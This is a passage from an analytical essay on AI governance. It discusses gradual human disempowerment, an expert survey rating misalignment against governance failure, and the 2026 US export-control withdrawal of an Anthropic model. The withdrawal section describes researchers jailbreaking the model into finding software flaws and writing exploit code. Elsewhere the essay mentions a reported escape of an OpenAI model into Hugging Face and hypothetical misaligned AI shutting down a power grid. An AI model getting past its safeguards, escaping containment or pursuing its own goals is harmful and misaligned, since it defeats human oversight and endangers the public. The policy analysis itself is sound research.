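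Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might never regain their influence because they would have lost the leverage to do so. Strikes would no longer cause much disruption, and the skills needed to run a ministry or a power company without AI would have faded. A country that withdrew from AI on its own would also become poorer and weaker than its rivals. These obstacles are plausible, but that does not show that nobody could ever overcome them.

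*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) uses a computer simulation to model institutions after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. In the simulation, visible crises use up money and expertise that governments would otherwise spend on prevention, so governments delegate more decisions to AI and become even less able to make decisions themselves. Human capacity falls to an irreversible level within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if the model includes safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. Sahoo concludes that ordinary safeguards only delay the outcome. But the simulation includes a threshold below which recovery is no longer feasible, and the point in dispute is whether the real world has such a threshold.

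Oil states offer some hope. Indonesia, Nigeria and Mexico all replaced authoritarian or one-party rule with competitively elected governments between 1998 and 2000, despite depending heavily on oil revenue. However, each earned far less from oil per person than Kuwait does, and their rulers still needed workers, soldiers and civil servants. No government has yet been able to do without all three groups, so there is no historical evidence on whether people could recover their influence over one that could.

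Governments could test parts of the last step now. A tax office, a court or an electricity company could run for a week each year without its AI systems, much as hospitals rehearse for power cuts. If the staff coped, the public would still have a practical way to withdraw authority from AI. Otherwise, officials would learn of the problem while experienced people were still available to train new staff.

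## A survey of 272 experts that rated both risks

Bostrom and Kulveit et al. describe how societies could fail to manage a dangerous technology, but they do not estimate how likely this is or compare it with the danger of misaligned AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham et al. (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks, including these two. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 14% for governance failure and about 17% for misalignment. Both percentages need careful reading because the two risks overlap and the survey defined catastrophe very broadly.

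### How the panel worked

The project's leaders work at the MIT FutureTech research group and the University of Queensland in Australia. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously several times and see the group's answers in between. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and repetition lets people who misread a question correct themselves. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, read one another's reasons and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

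Each expert chose the fields they knew and rated only the risks in those fields. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who gave 10 points to "catastrophic" was estimating a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. The published percentages are averages of these answers.

The experts rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". Saeri and colleagues kept this second description short because they feared that details, such as a share of national income, would distort the answers. They accept that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

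The panel's definition of governance failure was "inadequate regulatory frameworks and oversight mechanisms that fail to keep pace with AI development", so that nobody can manage the risks properly. This is close to the pacing problem. The definition does not clearly cover a regulator that has kept up but does not use its powers, as happened with the Federal Reserve and mortgages before 2008. Misalignment was listed as AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

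### What counted as a catastrophe

The experts had a table of ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech told them to use the highest level that any one kind of harm reached. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the catastrophic level included the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a total surveillance state, and "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

Some news coverage described catastrophe more narrowly than the survey did. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But an expert could have given the same answer while expecting a huge financial loss and no deaths. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic,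 even if society as a whole was flourishing.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" losses end at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion belongs to no level. They also acknowledge that the kinds of harm within a level may not be equally bad, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

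The breadth of the top level matters especially for governance failure, which can lead to very different disasters. The 2008 financial crisis would have far exceeded the threshold, and so would a permanent world dictatorship. The survey does not separate experts who were thinking of something like the financial crisis from those who were thinking of something like a dictatorship.

### The ratings

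The table below shows eight of the 24 risks. Most of the figures come from Saeri and colleagues. The starting figures for governance failure and environmental harm, and the reduced figure for false information, come from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade press account of the survey.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
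|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 5–10% | 29–64% |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose skills, such as deception or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. With mitigations, the figure for governance failure must fall between 5% and 10%, since all 24 risks stayed above 5% and only five others stayed above 10%.

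The three-point difference between misalignment and governance failure is too small to show which the panel considered worse. For competitive dynamics, which 68 experts rated, the 95% interval runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. If the answers of the 155 experts who rated governance failure varied as much, its interval would run from about 11% to 17%. A similar calculation for misalignment, based on the spread of answers about dangerous capabilities, gives about 12% to 22%, which overlaps a good deal with the range for governance failure.

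Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity instead of by the chance of a catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which numbers the levels from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic and weights each level by its probability. For example, a risk with a 10% chance of negligible harm, 20% of minor, 30% of substantial, 25% of severe and 15% of catastrophic harm would score

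(1 × 0.10) + (2 × 0.20) + (3 × 0.30) + (4 × 0.25) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.15

This method favours risks that are likely to do moderate damage. The top five, which scored from 3.44 to 3.49, were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Governance failure and misalignment both fell outside the top five, although misalignment had a higher chance of catastrophe than false information.

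In a separate question, the survey asked all 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and the fifth risk had 21.6%. Governance failure was not in the top five, but Michael Noetel, who wrote the first draft of the paper, said in *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken within five years* that it was among the experts' top priorities. The percentages support the weaker claim that experts consider governance failure a serious risk, roughly comparable to misalignment, but not that they consider it the gravest danger.

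### Governance failure as a cause of other harms

One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% and, in a written comment, called it "a direct cause of other harms", especially racing and unsafe deployment. The expert's example was a secret state programme to build autonomous weapons, which could then threaten people far from the battlefield they were designed for.

Another panellist argued that even AI companies are vulnerable to governance failure. A company that automates the whole economy could earn trillions of dollars, but if its system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold the company liable. Every company therefore has a reason to rush and to underspend on safety, and each company's employees are in danger from all the other companies.

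In both comments, weak governance is a risk factor, although the survey lists it as a separate risk. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 list had the same problem. An expert on another risk, the lack of transparency in AI systems, objected to this kind of entry, arguing that opacity does no great harm by itself and that its effects are "better captured by follow-on risks". The expert therefore gave it only a low chance of harm. By the same reasoning, governance failure would get a figure near zero, because almost all the deaths and losses would be counted under other entries.

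The average of 14% could therefore combine two different readings of the question. In a hypothetical case, a third of the raters count every disaster that better rules would have prevented and answer 40%, while the rest count only harm from the failure itself and answer 1%. The average would then be 14%, even though no rater gave an answer close to that.

### Counting the same disaster twice

Suppose a company racing to release an AI agent skips a test that no regulator requires, and the agent then pursues a goal of its own and shuts down a power grid, at a cost of $150 billion. An expert on misalignment would count this disaster under misalignment, and experts on governance, competition and dangerous capabilities could each count it under their own headings. The same disaster would then raise four of the percentages in the table.

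For two risks, the correct sum is

chance of either = chance of the first + chance of the second − chance of both

If misalignment and governance failure never caused the same catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 31% (17% + 14%). If every catastrophe caused by governance failure were also caused by misalignment, the chance would be only 17%, and weak governance would play a part in about four-fifths of the misalignment cases (14 ÷ 17). The survey had no question about the overlap, so its results are consistent with either extreme and anything in between. They therefore cannot show how much of the danger from misaligned AI comes from weak institutions.

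Adding all the risks together would be even worse, since the eight starting figures in the table already total about 138%. Treating the risks as independent avoids that impossible total but is just as misleading. With 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against any such combined figure because the categories overlap and the disasters may be connected.

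The list of risks did not make the overlap clear to the experts. It comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted more than 1,700 published descriptions of AI risks into 24 groups. One appendix to the survey says the repository's compilers designed the groups to be mutually exclusive, but a footnote in the main text says they placed each description in the most relevant group without treating the groups as exclusive. The footnote is more accurate, as the power-grid example suggests.

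### How much would ordinary safeguards help?

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how far the total risk would fall without it. The survey's two scenarios allow a rough version of this calculation for the lack of extra safeguards:

fall in misalignment risk = 17% − 9% = 8 percentage points

fall in risk from competitive dynamics = 17% − 7% = 10 percentage points

By the panel's estimates, ordinary and affordable efforts would remove nearly half of the risk from misalignment and more than half of the risk from competition. The misalignment result is evidence for people who stress institutions, because it suggests that the size of a danger usually considered technical depends heavily on how companies and governments behave. One misalignment expert wrote that much of the reduction would come from slower AI progress and from rules that force laboratories to adopt measures such as basic internal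 security.

The eight points do not all belong to institutions, however, because the scenario combines what governments do with what companies do of their own accord. A company that tests its models more carefully without any legal duty would also be making a pragmatic effort. The part that institutions contribute is

contribution of institutions = fall in risk × share of the fall that needs enforcement

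The value of institutions depends largely on how many of the useful steps companies would take without a law. Institutions would contribute all eight points if companies would take none of these steps voluntarily, but only two if companies would take three-quarters of them.

Saeri and colleagues doubt that they would. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the cost alone and loses ground to its competitors, while everyone shares the benefit. This reasoning applies most strongly to the ten points for competitive dynamics, because no company can end a race by itself. But those ten points cannot simply be added to the eight, since a race could lead a company to release a misaligned system.

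One panellist was more hopeful about industry, arguing that developers have an interest in avoiding an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which would turn the public and regulators against them. The panellist suggested that they could form a mutual insurance company, owned by its policyholders, that set minimum safety standards and policed its members. Governments would only need to encourage it. If the insurer could really inspect and penalise its members, it would itself be a governance institution, so the proposal still involves building one, but leaves the task to industry.

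The calculation could also be wrong in either direction for reasons unrelated to this dispute. "Cost-effective" efforts may exclude a demanding licensing system or a treaty with intrusive inspections, which might reduce the risk much further. One expert objected to the term for that reason, saying that the nuclear industry does not economise on safety. The business-as-usual scenario includes laws already in force, so the eight points exclude whatever those laws achieve.

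On the other hand, the experts may have lowered every rating by a roughly fixed amount without thinking much about particular policies. Average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale for all 24 risks, although regulators can influence some of them far more easily than others. One panellist noticed that their own figures had shifted by about five points and wondered how much of this came from a liking for round numbers. Saeri and colleagues add that high risks had more room to fall.

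The comparison is close to circular for governance failure itself, because business as usual already assumes that governments add no safeguards for AI, which is much of what governance failure means. In the other scenario governments do act, but the chance of catastrophe is still between 5% and 10%. That risk presumably comes from rules that arrive too late, fail in practice or stop at national borders.

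### Who should act

The panel also rated who is responsible for dealing with each risk and who is most vulnerable to it. It gave the highest responsibility ratings, usually 4 or 5 out of 5, to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. AI users and the wider public received similarly high ratings for vulnerability but much lower ones for responsibility.

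One panellist wrote that when governance fails, the officials in charge "likely are not directly hurt, they just failed in their jobs". Aviation and medicine have the same gap between the people who face the danger and the people who can prevent it. But regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug, and injured people can sue.

Saeri and colleagues also worry that the two responsible groups could fail together. Competition gives companies a reason to press governments for weaker rules, and weak rules leave careful companies exposed to competition from careless rivals. Another panellist said that firms that lobby against regulation should bear more of the responsibility for the consequences.

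The accounts of the survey are rather general about which institution is missing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers' own summary, calls for stronger controls, enforceable rules and coordination between countries. It mentions liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements, but does not propose a particular agency or treaty. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* notes that most existing frameworks are voluntary or state only principles, with little enforcement.

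The survey also did not test whether any of these remedies would work. It asked experts how dangerous each risk is, but not how easily or at what cost anyone could reduce it. The results therefore offer little support for the claim that more money or graduates would do the most good in governance. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study that would rate specific measures for effectiveness and feasibility.

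### Is the panel too pessimistic?

On the panel, 155 experts specialised in governance failure, the second most common specialism, and 125 in misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may worry more about their own subjects, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Both biases would raise the two percentages. The comparison between the risks would still hold if the biases raised both percentages equally, but nobody has shown that they did.

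A better comparison would use only the experts who rated both risks. At least eight of the 272 did, since 155 rated one risk and 125 rated the other, and the actual number is probably much higher. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether these experts also considered the two risks about equally dangerous.

The panel's make-up is another reason for caution. Of those who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine people reported working for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government, compared with 102 for universities. People from companies and governments might be more optimistic about what their organisations can do, or might know of problems that outsiders miss.

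The Delphi method did not produce agreement on the worst outcomes. Most experts expected substantial harm from AI, but they differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe was. Saeri and colleagues report particularly large differences over misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Researchers can count past frauds and cyberattacks, but for these risks they have no record of past catastrophes, such as takeovers by misaligned AI, from which to calculate a frequency.

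Forecasters have given much lower probabilities for a much deadlier event. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, compared with one million in the survey. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe of this size by 2030. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the typical AI specialist in the tournament gave 3% and the typical superforecaster about 0.4%.

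Much of the difference between the forecasts and the survey may come from their different thresholds for a catastrophe. The panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing one. If one in 60 of those catastrophes killed 800 million people, the chance of a disaster that large would be about 0.36%, close to the top of the forecasters' range. A ratio of about one in 2,000 would give the bottom of the range. The survey doesn't measure this ratio, because its highest level includes both a loss of $100 billion and the end of humanity.

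It is also unclear who was better informed. Superforecasters have a better record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has a long record of predicting AI catastrophes. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The Delphi panel saw three more years of progress, but it also finished before some relevant events. For example, Axios reported that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its containment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

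Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with those of prediction platforms, where one question covers 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. They find the results consistent "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference, so the true figure for governance failure could be 1.4% instead of 14%.

This weakens Saeri and colleagues' statement that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not accept such odds. But Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and they use 10% only as a convenient point of comparison.

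Even the lower figure would justify some spending. A 1.4% chance of losing $100 billion over five years is an expected loss of $1.4 billion. A regulator that halved the risk would save an average of $140 million a year, not counting deaths or losses above $100 billion. The survey can therefore support a case for new oversight without showing that governance failure is an existential danger.

### What five years leave out

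Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year horizon so that experts would reason from visible trends. That horizon suits cyberattacks better than slow changes in who holds power. They acknowledge that their scale may also have favoured sudden disasters, which are easier to picture. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose much of their economic influence before 2030 without the loss reaching any of the survey's thresholds.

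Some panellists did try to account for this. One, writing about the loss of human agency, estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic efforts, citing gradual disempowerment and lock-in. This expert thought cheap measures would rarely address such problems.

The short horizon probably makes governance failure look less dangerous than it is. The crash of 2008 came almost eight years after Congress exempted most derivatives from oversight. A panel that rated the exemption's risk in 2000 over a five-year period could have judged well and still rated it low. The short horizon may also understate the risk of misalignment, if the systems most capable of escaping human control arrive after 2030.

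## The United States in 2026: model licensing without a licensing law

When the survey's experts gave their last ratings in November 2025, the American government had never forced a company to withdraw a frontier model. Seven months later it did, three days after the model's release. Congress had passed no law for licensing AI models, so officials used a power meant for controlling exports.

### From Mythos to the executive order

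In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model is useful to both hackers and defenders. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic at first gave access only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could repair their own systems. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

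Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the company had refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which in effect barred defence contractors from using its technology.

White House officials argued for weeks over how strictly to regulate models like Mythos. They dropped a draft order in May that, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, would have required 90 days of testing. On 2 June President Trump signed a milder one, Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

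- Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers may ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids.
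- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section and does not affect their other powers. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court.

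In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, pointed out that the order did not define "covered frontier model". It also warned that dangerous models could be missed if a major developer did not take part, if officials set narrow criteria or if the review was too short. The order is about hacking, so it would probably not cover a model that pursued its own goals but had ordinary hacking skills.

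### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including software that blocks requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

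The concern turned out to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

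In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), Lawrence reported a different account from a senior administration official, who said that Anthropic's response to the problem had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic has an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but it described tests that others could repeat and reported that the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered Fable's safeguards extremely strong.

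The results on other models matter because of what a withdrawal can achieve:

benefit of withdrawal = fall in the chance of a disaster × harm the disaster would do

Suppose the withdrawal cost users $500 million, an invented figure. The withdrawal would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a possible $100 billion disaster by more than half a percentage point. If attackers can do the same job with a dozen other models, it hardly lowers that chance. The case for withdrawal would be stronger if officials feared that the jailbreak would expose the full abilities of Mythos, which no other public model had. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed none of them.

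Anthropic then trained a new safeguard that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It shared the partners' names with the government and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government approved a wide release on 8 July. This time officials had not needed a letter to get a company to comply. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, that Anthropic's treatment had served as an implicit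 threat to everyone else. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same view and calls the result an involuntary system of preapproval.

### A power borrowed from export law

The Commerce Department can quickly and confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, but it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Someone in Paris who asks Fable a question gets an answer, not a copy of the model. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and has written that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it. The department's letter to Anthropic also covered foreigners of every nationality, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of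 countries, including Russia and China.

The department could reply that using a model is a way of taking it. In distillation, a laboratory asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The essay argues that the reply is weak because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

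A legal technology company sued over the letter on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the case. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts review agency actions, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no clear way to appeal.

### Seven pages that nobody may read

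Officials finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages that month, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the framework had been revealed "very partly".

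On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. One of them is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government refused to release the records despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

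In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the online journal Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies that joined could still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its launch.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to fail them on purpose, and attackers would learn which abilities most worried officials. But the government could tell a company when a decision is due, who makes it and how to contest it without revealing anything about the tests. Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the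 rules, while most makers of open-source models had not seen them.

### For and against improvising

The best argument for improvising is speed. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury et al., 2026) found that several federal measures on AI took more than a year from proposal to enactment, and one took 664 days. At the slower pace, a bill introduced in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, would become law in early 2028. The government instead issued its order within two months and stopped Fable within three days.

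The decision was also easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended, and officials reversed it after 18 days. A statute drafted during the alarm in April might have written tests into law that were obsolete by autumn. The episode also produced useful commitments from Anthropic, which promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and faster warning of serious jailbreaks. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

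The objections are mostly about who holds the power and what stops them from misusing it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including ones unrelated to safety. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the list of partners is secret.

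Some people think the Fable letter was itself an abuse. A writer quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were less worried about the model than eager to punish a company they were feuding with. Two court rulings, neither about export controls, give this suspicion mixed support. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found in August that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech, while an appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September.

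David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for the opposite reason, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting the best American models abandoned the strategy for winning the AI race. Any American rule, however well drafted, would also face a related problem. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that officials could hardly sustain the restriction while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. If Kimi K2.7 can write the same exploit, an American licensing agency could not have kept it from attackers.

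The government stopped a model quickly, with one letter, which counts against the view that states are always too slow. It has been much slower to build anything lasting, and what it had in June was not yet a governance institution. Government testers had examined the safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers detected the problem. Officials decided without published criteria. Enforcement worked because Anthropic obeyed a letter of doubtful legality on the day it arrived, and a company with less to lose might have gone to court. The Council on Foreign Relations calls such methods "ad hoc legal contortions" and attributes them to the lack of a federal AI law. The European Commission, by contrast, has had statutory power to restrict models since August.

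Neither the danger nor the remedy came close to being a catastrophe. Anthropic knew of no harm from the jailbreak, and users lost access to one product for less than three weeks. A statute requiring the government to give its reasons would probably have shortened the dispute, since both sides could have checked within days whether other models did the same thing. We can only guess how much such a law would help with a more dangerous model. Without one, the same officials might again act in three days, or a judge might by then have ruled that answering a question is not an export.

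### What the government can do for itself

The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, which agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major models before and after release. The centre has little money for testing. Congress allotted its predecessor up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, whereas Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023.

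Executive Order 14409 added tasks but no money. It created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in the next year's budget. Anthropic has offered to fill some of the gap with its engineers and a large amount of computing power for government tests. The offer would help, but it would leave the government reliant on a company it is supposed to examine.

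Officials are meanwhile adopting AI. The Government Accountability Office counted 32 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later. On 5 June 2026 Trump directed the national security agencies to speed up their use of the most advanced models. The government is therefore a major customer of the companies it restrains, and its departments disagree about how much those companies should restrict their models. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department penalised Anthropic within a few months of each other, the first for restricting a model too much and the second for restricting one too little.

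Hung and colleagues looked at federal attention more broadly, examining 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of the 24 risks in the expert survey, they counted how many documents mentioned it and how many described clear measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
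|---|---|---|
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 | 48 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

Governance failure appears in 39% of the documents and misalignment in fewer than 6%, although the survey's experts thought the two were about equally dangerous. Federal officials and legislators therefore write about governance failure often. Hung and colleagues counted only documents that discussed how oversight might fail, so the 39% excludes those that merely set up a committee or a reporting line. The risk in the last row is the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and none of the documents contains a detailed measure against it.

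These are counts of words, and a bill that died in committee has the same weight as a law in force. The collection leaves out classified papers and general laws that also apply to AI, and it ends before the events of 2026. An AI model did the sorting, after the researchers had compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents. Hung and colleagues caution that heavy coverage does not guarantee effective governance. For example, the derivatives market would have scored well on mentions before 2008 because Congress had devoted a whole statute to exempting it from regulation.

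### Examiners by invitation

In the autumn, the two companies began giving outsiders access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, now had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

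OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has agreed with OpenAI what it will look at and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay, and even a three-week delay would have been longer than the whole dispute over Fable.

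METR's staff have less power than the bank examiners to whom they are compared. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR's staff can publish a warning, but they cannot stop a release, and no law obliges Anthropic to keep them. They could still have been useful in June, when the company and the government disagreed about whether weaker models could do what Fable had done. An examiner whom both trusted could have told officials the answer within a day or two.

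Embedded staff can also see how a company uses a model before its release, which export controls barely cover. This matters for loss of control because an AI system can escape from a laboratory or sabotage work there even if the public has never used it. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports from companies insufficient. Its director of American policy wants the law to require companies to report serious incidents, and wants the government to be able to investigate them and see more of what happens inside the laboratories.

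### Proposals in Congress

The bills before Congress would create different powers. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, would require developers to evaluate certain systems before deploying them. It mainly targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it would have done little about Fable's hacking skills. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is more relevant, with provisions on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.

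Testing alone would not settle what happens when a model fails. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as the executive branch discloses the restriction, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

On the evening it switched off Fable, Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need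 a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that provision. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

Under Anthropic's draft, the June letter would almost certainly have failed, since a handful of minor software flaws is not an imminent catastrophe. That would have spared users a pointless interruption. But the same test could also prevent the government from stopping a model that should be stopped. Suppose government testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model would let amateurs build a biological weapon. The company could release the model if the law requires the government to prove the danger, but not if the law requires the company to prove safety, as American law does for new medicines.

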